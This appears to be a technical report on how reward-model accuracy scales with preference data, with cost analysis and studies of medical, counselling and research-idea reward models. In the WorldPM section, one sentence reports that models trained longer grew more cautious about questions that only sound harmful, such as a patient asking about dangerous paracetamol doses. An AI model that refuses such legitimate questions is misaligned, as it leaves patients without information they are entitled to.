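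New pairs are therefore usually a better purchase than repeat labels on existing pairs. A modest number of repeats is still worth buying to measure how often physicians disagree, and the test set may need them too. Repeats also help when a single pair is the only evidence about a dangerous mistake, though finding more pairs with that mistake would be better.

*ResponseRank* offers a more ambitious use for repeated labels. Its starting point is that unanimous physicians probably see a wider gap than physicians who split three to one. The method ranks comparisons by such a sign of strength and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. If s₁ is the score gap in the stronger comparison and s₂ the gap in the weaker one, training maximises

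e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

This pushes both gaps above zero and s₁ above s₂. When the ranking contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

The experiments used MultiPref, a dataset of general prompts in which two people with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. The full training set had about 5,800 usable pairs. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores, in per cent, averaged over 30 runs.

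| Share of training pairs | Bradley-Terry | Agreement among four labellers | Stated strength | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 29.6 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 32.0 |
| 30% | 40.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 49.5 | 46.2 | 40.2 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 43.2 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 47.2 |

Using agreement added 3 points with all the data. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair had four labels. It therefore used about 280 labels, on 70 pairs, for every 100 labels in the ordinary method.

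Labeling a quarter of the pairs four times each costs as much as labeling all the pairs once. Based on the table, the first option would score about 39, between the results for 20% and 30%, while the second scored 52.6. **For a project short of labels, new pairs were far more valuable than repeated labels.** Agreement among labels is useful mainly when a team already has repeated labels for another reason.

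On held-out MultiPref pairs, agreement raised accuracy from 71.0% to 73.2% with only 10% of the training set, and from 71.2% to 75.4% with 50%. But much of the second gain came from avoiding overfitting, since stopping Bradley-Terry training after two passes through the data instead of three gave 74.2%.

The other signals were less useful. Asking labellers whether their preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points to the full-data RewardBench 2 score, and using agreement as a target probability in ordinary Bradley-Terry training added 0.5. Neither gain was statistically significant. Using response time to measure strength, on the theory that people decide faster when the gap is wide, lowered the score by more than 5 points and did no better than random strengths, which scored 47.7. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that response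 times carry information about strength. In MultiPref, however, the recorded times included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions, and they were almost uncorrelated with agreement.

A physician who has just read two drafts can quickly say whether the preference is slight or clear. The health service could reasonably record that answer, but it should not plan on needing fewer comparisons because of it.

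## How does reward model accuracy grow with the size of the dataset?

In published experiments, doubling the preference data has raised pairwise accuracy by almost zero to nearly five percentage points. A team cannot use the theory of feature counting to predict where in that range its project will fall, so it has to measure the gain.

### Measuring a learning curve

A learning curve plots a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs against the number of training pairs. To measure one, a team shuffles its training pairs and trains one model on the first 1,000, another on the first 2,000, and so on. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so a larger subset cannot do better just because it is a different, luckier sample. The team tests every model on the same held-out pairs and keeps all the pairs from one prompt together in either the training or the test data.

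The team then repeats the procedure with new shuffles and random seeds, because two runs on the same amount of data can differ by a couple of points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used nested subsets, adding prompts in a fixed order to grow the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

Over a limited range, the curve is often close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

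accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(n),

where n is the number of pairs and b is the slope per doubling. If b is 1 point, going from 1,000 pairs to 2,000 gains a point, and so does going from 32,000 to 64,000. At $2 to $18 per physician's judgement, the first of those points costs $2,000 to $18,000 and the second $64,000 to $576,000.

### The early figure of one point per doubling

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made the best-known measurement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many comparisons added about 3.3 points. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

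*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a similar formula to comparisons of how helpful an assistant's answers were:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data gains 1.0 point, close to the earlier figure, but doubling the model gains only 0.5. The formula did not carry over to other data. When the same team trained on the summary comparisons, the curves looked quite different, with an apparent break somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

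Later work confirmed that the gain from doubling the dataset varies between datasets and models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured curves on four public datasets with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. Larger models gained less per doubling on every dataset. Pretrained models have improved a great deal since 2020, so a project today will probably start at a higher accuracy and have less to gain.

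How quickly accuracy rises with dataset size also depends on the test. *ResponseRank* includes learning curves for human preferences from MultiPref, at about the scale a small project could afford. These are the results for ordinary Bradley-Terry training with two passes through the data, averaged over 30 runs.

| Training pairs (approximate) | Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs | Score on RewardBench 2 |
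|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.8% | 29.9% |
| 1,160 | 73.5% | 32.9% |
| 2,320 | 73.6% | 38.8% |
| 4,640 | 74.5% | 48.8% |

On RewardBench 2, which covers other kinds of prompts and requires picking the best of several responses, each doubling of the dataset raised accuracy by more than the one before. Someone who looked only at the MultiPref column might stop collecting at 1,160 pairs. Some of the gain on RewardBench 2 may come from a general skill, such as noticing that an answer is off topic, which a medical reward model could learn from cheap general data.

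### Fifteen million votes

Few projects can pay for enough labels to see how far a learning curve extends. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes instead of paid labels. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets from other sources. The results fell into three groups.

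**Adversarial tests** pair a sound answer with one that looks good but contains a planted error or misses the question. The loss fell as a power law on all three of these tests at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same proportion.

**Objective tests** have checkable answers, in areas such as code, mathematics and scientific knowledge. Model size mattered most here. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.

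Subjective tests record the preferences of particular judges: visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators, or GPT-4. At every model size, the loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure barely changed and the second slowly rose. As the model stopped relying on length, it agreed less with judges who like long answers. After correcting for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model scored better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests, but more data still did not help. The correction made little difference on the trained annotators' labels, so style cannot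 be the whole explanation.

The team also had the 72-billion-parameter model choose the best of 256 answers, and an AI judge graded its choices. On AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to score longer answers higher, results peaked at 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, results kept improving until 10 million pairs.

Physicians' comparisons mix all three kinds of judgement. Whether a draft gets a drug interaction right is objective, and a friendly draft with a dangerous error is an adversarial case. The WorldPM results suggest that accuracy on such pairs could keep rising long after accuracy on tone has levelled off. The health service should therefore plot accuracy on these pairs separately, and do the same for pairs in which the shorter draft won.

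### Forum votes as a starting point

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on three smaller preference datasets and compared the results with those of models that had not been trained on the forum data. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's average gains in accuracy from starting with WorldPM, in percentage points, after correction for style.

| Type of test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
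|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The smallest dataset gained the most from the WorldPM start. With it, 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs gave an average of 74.9% on the objective tests, compared with 72.2% for 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without it. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so their results don't form a single learning curve. Changes of half a point could easily be due to chance.

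The gains were already substantial after 5 million forum pairs, and beyond that only the objective scores rose consistently. Later in training, the models also became more cautious about questions that merely sound harmful. This could matter in medicine, where a patient who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous usually needs an answer.

### Size against quality

Reward models trained on larger general datasets often score lower than those trained on smaller ones. On RewardBench, an older general benchmark, Shen, Sharma and Qin found that a model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They also found that adding data from the same source did not always help and sometimes hurt. Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model scored 84.4%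 on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered public preference data from more than 40 sources and tested an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small seed dataset did not improve performance. When they corrected or removed doubtful labels, the average benchmark score kept rising as they added data. Training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

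The team also tested what made human checking work. Annotators curated three similar sets of preference pairs, each with a different amount of help, and the team added each set to the seed data.

| What the annotators worked with | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| (Seed data only) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
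| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the measured gain from unaided annotators may not be real. The full protocol made a clear difference. One physician who can look up an interaction and follow written rules for weighing safety against clarity may therefore be more useful than several who label quickly from memory. Curation by language models alone added only 0.1 points, although today's models would probably do better.

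Filtering with an existing reward model is cheaper but risky for a specialised project. When Wang and colleagues dropped the Quora pairs on which a strong reward model disagreed with the voters, the RewardBench score rose from 69.0% to 85.4%. They also ran a similar filter on StackExchange, and a model trained on the rejected pairs scored 16% to 20%, far below chance. They conclude that the rejected votes express real preferences rather than noise, but even random votes would give this result, because pairs chosen for disagreeing with the filter teach the opposite of its standard. Either way, filtering physicians' labels like this would remove the cases in which physicians depart from the general standard, and those are the labels the health service most needs.

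Which pairs are chosen can shift a learning curve as much as the quality of the pairs. The sixfold saving that Melikidze and colleagues report is equivalent to doubling the dataset about 2.6 times.

### Why a curve flattens

Wrong labels in the test set put a ceiling on measured accuracy, about 82% for a single physician's labels. If each test label is wrong with probability e, independently of the model's mistakes, then

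measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score only 75.6% against the physicians' labels. Noise in the labels also makes improvements look smaller, so a true gain of 1 point appears as 0.64 points.

A reward model can agree with labellers almost as often as they agree with each other and still fall short of this ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues report that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, while the labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. By the same rough calculation as for the physicians, 66.9% agreement implies that each labeller had an error rate of about 21%, so a perfect model could have reached about 79%.

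Wrong labels in the training set instead make each pair less informative, so the curve rises later. When Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped 30% of the training labels, their models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. They describe this as robust, but a model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would be at 55%, barely better than guessing. On UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena data, models kept 92% to 95%, which would be a loss of 3 to 5 points from the same peak. By the formula for random slips, flipping 30% of labels multiplies the number of pairs needed by 6.25, or 2.6 doublings. At one to two points per doubling, that predicts a similar loss.

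A curve can also be flat because the model already learned the preference in pretraining, as a strong model probably did for warfarin and ibuprofen. If most test pairs are like this, average accuracy will hardly change, even while the model learns a lot about the service's own rules.

The test set may also have become too easy. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks. In the WorldPM experiments, every 72-billion-parameter model scored above 96% on RewardBench's chat section, which leaves little room to show improvement.

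Average accuracy can hide a reward model's weaknesses on harder pairs. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

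A flat curve can even come from the training settings. In *ResponseRank*, the overfitting from a third pass kept accuracy on MultiPref at about 71% however many pairs the team used. These checks help to separate the causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Get several more physicians' verdicts on a sample of test pairs | Accuracy is still rising on pairs where they all agree |
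| Base model already knows | Ask the base model, or a general reward model, to judge the test pairs before training | It is already about as accurate as the trained model |
| Test set too easy | Write new pairs with small but important differences | Accuracy is lower on them and still rising |
| Training settings | Vary the number of passes, the learning rate and the base model | The whole curve moves |

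The curve can be flat for more than one reason at once. Pairs on which all physicians agree are also easier, so the useful evidence of wrong labels is how accuracy on those pairs changes as the dataset grows, not how high it is. If none of the checks explains the flat curve, the new pairs may be too similar to the old ones, and the service should collect different questions and drafts before it buys more labels.

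### Running a pilot

Suppose the health service has paid for 2,000 training pairs and a separate test set. It can measure its own curve as follows:

1. Shuffle the prompts and form nested subsets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs.
2. Train a reward model on each subset, choosing the number of passes separately for each size on a small validation set.
3. Repeat with at least five shuffles and seeds, and average the test accuracy at each size.
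4. Fit a straight line to accuracy against log₂(n), both overall and for important groups such as pairs with a dangerous draft.
5. Compare the results with the untrained base model and with the ceiling set by label noise.

Training runs cost much less than physicians' time, so it is worth doing many. In *ResponseRank*, runs at the same dataset size typically had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If errors at the four sizes are independent and the curve is a straight line, that spread gives the following uncertainty.

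| Runs per size | Standard error of the slope (points per doubling) | 95% margin at 4,000 pairs | 95% margin at 16,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | ±4.1 | ±6.9 |
| 5 | 0.34 | ±1.8 | ±3.1 |
| 20 | 0.17 | ±0.9 | ±1.5 |

With one run per size, the pilot could not distinguish a slope of 1.1 from zero. Even the lower rows understate the uncertainty, because all the runs draw on the same 2,000 pairs and so don't measure how much a different 2,000 would have changed the result. The test set also adds sampling error.

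Not knowing the shape of the curve is an even bigger problem. Suppose the average accuracies are 66.0%, 68.1%, 69.4% and 70.9%. The best-fitting straight line rises 1.6 points per doubling and predicts 75.8% at 16,000 pairs. A curve whose gains shrink by a fifth with each doubling fits the four points just as well, but it predicts 73.3% at 16,000 pairs and never goes above 75.9%.

If the service wants 75% accuracy, the straight line says it needs about 11,000 pairs. Allowing for the standard error of the slope with five runs per size, the answer could be anywhere from 5,000 to 80,000. According to the flattening curve, it is nearly 500,000. **A pilot of this size can help decide whether to buy the next 2,000 pairs, but it cannot say how many pairs a distant target will take.**

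Forecasts that extrapolate from the first doubling of the dataset can be too high or too low. In the MultiPref experiments, that doubling raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 1.7 points. Extending that slope to 4,640 pairs predicts 76.9%, but the models reached 74.5%. On RewardBench 2, the same method predicts 38.9%, but the models reached 48.8%.

The service can test its own forecasts in the same way, by fitting the line to the three smaller subsets and predicting accuracy at 2,000 pairs before checking the actual result. If the prediction is close and the slope is still steep enough to justify the price of more data, it can buy enough pairs to double the dataset again and refit the line.

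## How much data have reward models for specialised domains needed?

Published reward models for medicine, counselling and research proposals have used between 3,000 and about 50,000 preference pairs. These figures are a poor guide for a team whose pilot cannot forecast how much data a distant target requires, because experts labelled few of the pairs and none of the projects below tested whether fewer expert labels would have been enough.

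*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trained a judge of medical answers on data from iCliniq, a website where patients ask doctors questions. *GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) also used iCliniq data, but with a different method. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduced PsyCoPref, a dataset of replies to people seeking counselling. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored medical answers against written criteria, and *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored proposals for AI research.

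| Project and domain | Training pairs | Source of the labels | Base model | Accuracy | Other models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (GFRIEND), medical answers | 3,000 | iCliniq data, with no expert labelling described | Llama 3 8B | 83% | GPT-4o, prompted: 81% |
| Zhao and colleagues (GEM), medical answers | 3,000 | Experts or heuristics | Llama 3 8B | 78.2% | No such comparison |
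| Zhang and colleagues, counselling | 34,329 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | Best general reward model: 87.3%. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted: 88.2% |
| Geng and colleagues, medical answers | About 50,000 | GPT-4.1, using criteria that physicians helped to refine | Qwen3 8B | 86.6% | General reward model: 59.0%. GPT-5, prompted: 76.4% |
| Xin and colleagues, research ideas | 19,670 | Peer reviews, citations and automatic comparisons | Qwen3 8B | 67.8% (reviews), 72.4% (citations) | Best general reward model: 51.9% and 50.8%. Best prompted model: 62.8% and 58.8% |

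The accuracies cannot be compared across rows because some tests are much easier than others. Two therapists agreed on 87% of the counselling pairs they both judged, whereas two physicians agree on only about 70% of ordinary pairs of answers to health questions.

### Three thousand medical pairs

For GFRIEND, Zhao and colleagues turned the iCliniq data into 3,500 examples, mostly from one specialty or disease area, each with a question, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. They trained on 3,000 and tested on the other 500.

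GFRIEND is a generative reward model, which means that it writes out its reasoning about two answers and then names the better one. Its training gets several examples out of each label:

1. Fine-tune the language model on questions with worked reasoning.
2. Have it judge each labelled pair several times, with different prompts and random seeds, without seeing the label.
3. Sort the judgements by whether they match the label and by how confident the model was.
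4. Pair every correct judgement with every incorrect one, and train the model to prefer the correct one. Pairs in which both judgements were confident get the most weight.

If two of five judgements are correct, one label yields six training pairs. These pairs may teach the model to make better use of medical knowledge it already has, but they contain no new information about which answer is better.

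GFRIEND matched 83% of the test labels. Llama 3 8B, the model it started from, matched 51% when simply prompted, and GPT-4o matched 81%. With 500 test pairs, a two-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance.

GFRIEND's lead was much larger over an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which scored only 68% after training on the same 3,000 pairs. But this baseline looks weak, because after training on 3,000 general pairs it scored 46.7% on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is worse than guessing. In *ResponseRank*, Bradley-Terry training on 580 MultiPref pairs reached about 72% on human preferences, so a better-trained baseline might have come much closer to GFRIEND.

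The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Accuracy was 67.9% without the repeated judgements and 66.2% without the weighting, both slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 68.5% in that experiment. The full method reached 83.9%. It is odd that neither part helps alone but the two together add about 15 points, so the result needs replicating.

GEM uses its labels differently. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred answers. The model then wrote up to five chains of reasoning for each question, and the team scored each chain by

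score = −(uncertainty about the final answer) + λ × (average uncertainty at the most uncertain steps),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The score favours reasoning that considers several possibilities but ends in a confident answer. Further training makes chains with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Because the score contains no preference label, the labels act mainly through the first stage.

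GEM matched 78.2% of the labels on 500 medical pairs, compared with 72.5% for a reward model combined with PPO and 70.1% for DPO. (The paper's text swaps the two baselines' figures.) The team calls these labels medical-expert preferences, but its description of the dataset says they could come from experts or "heuristic signals" and gives no breakdown. The team also used the same 500 pairs to decide how long to train, so 78.2% is probably a little too high.

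The two experiments suggest that a small model can reach about 80% on a restricted set of medical questions with 3,000 pairs. GPT-4o did as well without any, so the main reason to collect the pairs would be to get a small model that the health service can run cheaply on its own computers.

### Labels from another language model

Zhang and colleagues collected 26,483 messages in which people describe a problem to a counsellor. Four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, replied to each message in the role of a therapist. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for the client's own decisions. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write the principles. The team averaged the seven ratings and kept only pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least 1 point.

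Two professional therapists then judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 and the other on 170. If all three made errors independently, the first therapist was wrong on about 3% of the pairs, the second on about 11%, and GPT-4o on about 5%. GPT-4o was therefore about as reliable as a therapist on pairs with a wide gap. The team had already removed the close pairs, so this check doesn't show how reliable GPT-4o is on those.

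Using GPT-4o saved a lot of money. Each therapist earned $1,500 for judging roughly 500 items of various kinds, or about $3 per item. At that rate, having one therapist label each of the 34,329 training pairs would have cost about $100,000.

To measure the value of domain data, the team trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a general dataset, with and without PsyCoPref. Adding PsyCoPref raised accuracy on the counselling test from 81.6% to 97.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 81.7% to 97.5% for one with 8 billion.

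Those gains partly reflect how well the reward models learned to copy GPT-4o, which also labelled the test set. GPT-4o agreed with the therapists on 88.5% of the pairs they judged. By the label-noise formula, 97.6% agreement with GPT-4o corresponds to about 87% agreement with a therapist, and 81.6% corresponds to about 74%. The gain from domain data is then about 12 points instead of 16, assuming that the reward model's disagreements with GPT-4o are unrelated to the therapists'.

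A second experiment fixed the total at 10,000 pairs and varied the mixture, using the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Counselling test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 general pairs | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| 5,000 general and 5,000 counselling | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| 10,000 counselling pairs | 96.3% | 74.5% |

Replacing half of the counselling pairs with general ones lowered the score on the counselling test by half a point and raised the RewardBench score by 15 points. So a team with few domain labels should usually mix in general data, especially if its policy will sometimes face questions from outside the domain. But the general baseline scored 81.7% in one experiment and 85.5% in the other, so the value of the counselling data is uncertain by several points.

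ProMedical also relied on language models for its labels, but physicians had a larger role. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a set of criteria for each question, covering the medical content an answer needs, extras such as empathy, and safety. Physicians corrected batches of 500, and Geng and colleagues put the corrected examples into the prompt for the next batch. By the end, 96.4% of the criteria passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers on each criterion and agreed with the physicians 93.2% of the time.

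To rank two answers, the team first compares their safety violations, then their medical content, and only then the extras, so a kind tone can't make up for a dangerous error. The health service's own standard for draft replies is similar.

The reward model takes one criterion as an extra input, so each pair yields as many training examples as it has useful criteria. In the test set, 795 samples produced 5,505 criterion-level comparisons, about seven per sample. If the training data are similar, the 50,000 samples contain about 350,000 labels, so the sample count greatly understates the amount of supervision.

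Licensed physicians labelled the whole test set. The table separates the results by type of criterion.

| Model | Medical content | Extras | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model (8B) | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| General reward model (8B) | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% | 59.0% |

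GPT-5 was slightly better at judging medical content. The specialised model's overall lead comes from safety, where it got 201 of only 230 comparisons right and GPT-5 got 178. The specialised model also had the advantage of training on criteria from the same pipeline. Even so, it is plausible that GPT-5 already had the medical knowledge and that training helped most with the project's own definition of an unacceptable answer.

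### Labels that a field already produces

Some fields record expert judgements as part of their normal work. Research conferences, for example, have reviewers score papers, then accept or reject them. Xin and colleagues used these decisions as preference labels. They used a language model to reduce each paper to an anonymous summary of its question, motivation, method and planned experiments, so the reward model would score the idea rather than the finished work.

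The team added pairs of similar papers in which one had more citations than the other. It also made synthetic pairs, some by pairing a strong language model's idea with a weak one's, and others by deliberately worsening one aspect of an idea. No expert had to label any of the 19,670 training pairs for the project.

Acceptance and citations are imperfect measures of an idea's quality. When people judged the ideas themselves on 200 benchmark items, they agreed with the winner based on acceptance or citations 84.5% of the time. A perfect judge of ideas might therefore score only about 85% on this test, so the scores of 67.8% and 72.4% may be better than they look.

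Models also learn different standards from citation labels and review labels. SciJudge, an earlier model trained on citations, got 60.6% of the citation pairs right but only 51.6% of the review pairs. IdeaReward, which was trained on both kinds of label, did better on both tests.

The team then tested the model in practice by having it choose the best of seven generated ideas for each of 60 research topics. Two experts compared its choices with those of other models. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred its choice to that of a general reward model 81.6% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-5.5's 63.3% of the time, but this preference was not statistically significant.

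A health service may have similar records. If nurses already edit and send drafts, the system could log which drafts they sent unchanged. A busy nurse might send a mediocre draft unchanged, though, so the service should check a sample against physicians' judgements before training on thousands of these records.

### Starting from a general reward model

A general reward model needs no domain labels, but its quality in a new domain is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that ranked highly on RewardBench, and the models scored 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% on counselling pairs. Size doesn't fully explain the spread, because the model that scored 69.2% has 27 billion parameters, while the team's own 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.6% after training only on HelpSteer2.

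Xin and colleagues tested eight general reward models on research ideas. All eight were close to chance on reviews, and none did much better than chance on citations. When one idea came from a person and the other from a language model, the models agreed with the experts only 8% to 41% of the time, because they tended to favour the language model's idea. A reward model with this bias would do worse than chance at choosing between a physician's answer and a generated one.

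Fine-tuning can correct some of these faults, and in the WorldPM experiments, starting from a general model helped most with the smallest dataset. A team should first test several general reward models on its own labelled pairs, then use the best one as the baseline for any model trained on domain data.

### Prompting a strong model as judge

A prompted judge can follow written instructions, so a team can write down its standard instead of teaching it through thousands of examples. The team still needs some expert labels to check that the judge applies the standard correctly.

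Published comparisons can understate how well prompted judges perform. In the counselling experiments, Llama 3.1 70B was asked only which reply was better, without being given the seven principles that had determined the labels, and still got 88.2% right. The trained model's lead of nearly 10 points might shrink if the prompt included those principles. Several of the judges in these studies, such as GPT-4o, are also much weaker than today's best models.

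Medical images have been harder. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three general practitioners to compare two answers in each of 1,026 cases that included an image. Open models with up to 13 billion parameters agreed with 51% to 65% of the practitioners' verdicts. Even the leading commercial models of the time did only moderately well, and medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision scored close to chance. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement of other models' answers. In ProMedical's results, Meditron, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, also scored only 53.4% overall.

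A prompted judge can also label data for a smaller reward model, as GPT-4o did for PsyCoPref. The smaller model takes less compute to run on hundreds of drafts per question, but it learns the judge's consistent mistakes. Physicians should therefore focus on labelling the kinds of pair that the judge gets wrong.

### Written criteria from a few dozen pairs

Labelled pairs can also help a language model write the criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used only 70 general preference pairs for this. A language model proposes criteria that might explain a label, checks whether they reproduce it, and revises them if they don't. A second step merges the criteria into a short list, which a prompted judge applies to new responses.

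Information theory helps to explain how so few pairs could be enough. If 18% of labels are wrong, as with the physicians' labels on health questions, each comparison supplies at most 0.32 bits. Seventy comparisons therefore supply at most 22 bits, enough in principle to pick one list of criteria out of about four million. Picking 20 features from 4,096 requires 179 bits, or at least 560 comparisons at the same error rate. The language model reduces the number needed because it already favours plausible criteria, so the comparisons only have to select among those.

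A small sample can miss rare mistakes. If a dangerous mistake appears in 2% of pairs, there is a 24% chance that 70 random pairs contain no example of it. Physicians should therefore write down the rare but serious criteria themselves and use the labelled pairs to find common ones they forgot.

Better criteria can improve a reward model without adding preference pairs. Geng and colleagues relabelled the medical dataset UltraMedical-Preference using criteria from three different methods, and trained Qwen3 8B on each version. With the original labels, accuracy was 80.5%. With the new labels it ranged from 79.0% to 81.9%, so one set of criteria made the reward model slightly worse. Training on a separate label for each criterion raised the best method's accuracy to 83.6%, and giving it access to medical references raised accuracy to 84.3%.

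If each doubling of the dataset adds one or two points, a gain of 3.8 points would otherwise take two to four doublings. For a project that pays physicians, spending a few days on criteria could be a much better investment than collecting thousands of extra comparisons.

### When transfer fails

All three substitutes assume that judgement carries over from one kind of data to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this for reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. They trained a small model on half of a dataset with its original labels, used it to relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels. They then compared the larger model with its small teacher on the same dataset and on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness.

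Gains on the training dataset often did not carry over to other datasets. With Qwen models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the student beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that dataset but by only 0.5 on the RAIL dataset. Conversely, one method with Llama models beat the teacher by 6 to 10 points on two other datasets but fell almost 16 points behind it on the training dataset.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful features with ones that work only on the training data. They tried adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers close to their pretrained values:

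loss = preference loss + λ × (squared distance from the pretrained features).

This gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it did not always solve the problem. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points behind its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, found a much larger drop in a different setting. Their reward models estimated how close an agent was to finishing a task in one of five text environments, such as an online shop or a simulated kitchen. A model's prediction error corresponds to a correlation with true progress of about 0.84 on the environment it was trained on and about 0.28 on the other four. A prompted 14-billion-parameter model reached about 0.64 without training on these tasks. A team that expects to work outside its training domain may therefore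 do better with a prompted judge than with a specialised reward model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well policies trained to summarise Reddit posts could summarise news articles. An AI judge compared each model's summary with the reference. Llama 3.1 8B beat the reference 36% of the time after fine-tuning on Reddit alone. Adding news articles with their reference summaries, but no preference labels for news, raised this to 57%. Training on news summaries from a larger model raised it to 83%.

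The team built preference pairs in the same way, by always marking the larger model's response as better than the reference. The evaluation also measures whether responses beat the reference, so part of the improvement may come from this match. Training on the larger model's output also made the policy's responses much less varied. That would make best-of-N less useful to a health service, because choosing among 16 nearly identical drafts achieves very little.

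Some changes of domain have little effect. When Karouzos and colleagues moved from questions about engineering to questions about cooking, the differences were small and went in both directions. The service will probably have more trouble moving from patients' questions to discharge letters than from one clinic's questions to another's.

### Has anyone varied only the number of expert labels?

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that varies the number of expert labels within one domain while keeping the prompts, responses, base model and training method fixed. None of the studies described here does this, and such experiments seem to be rare.

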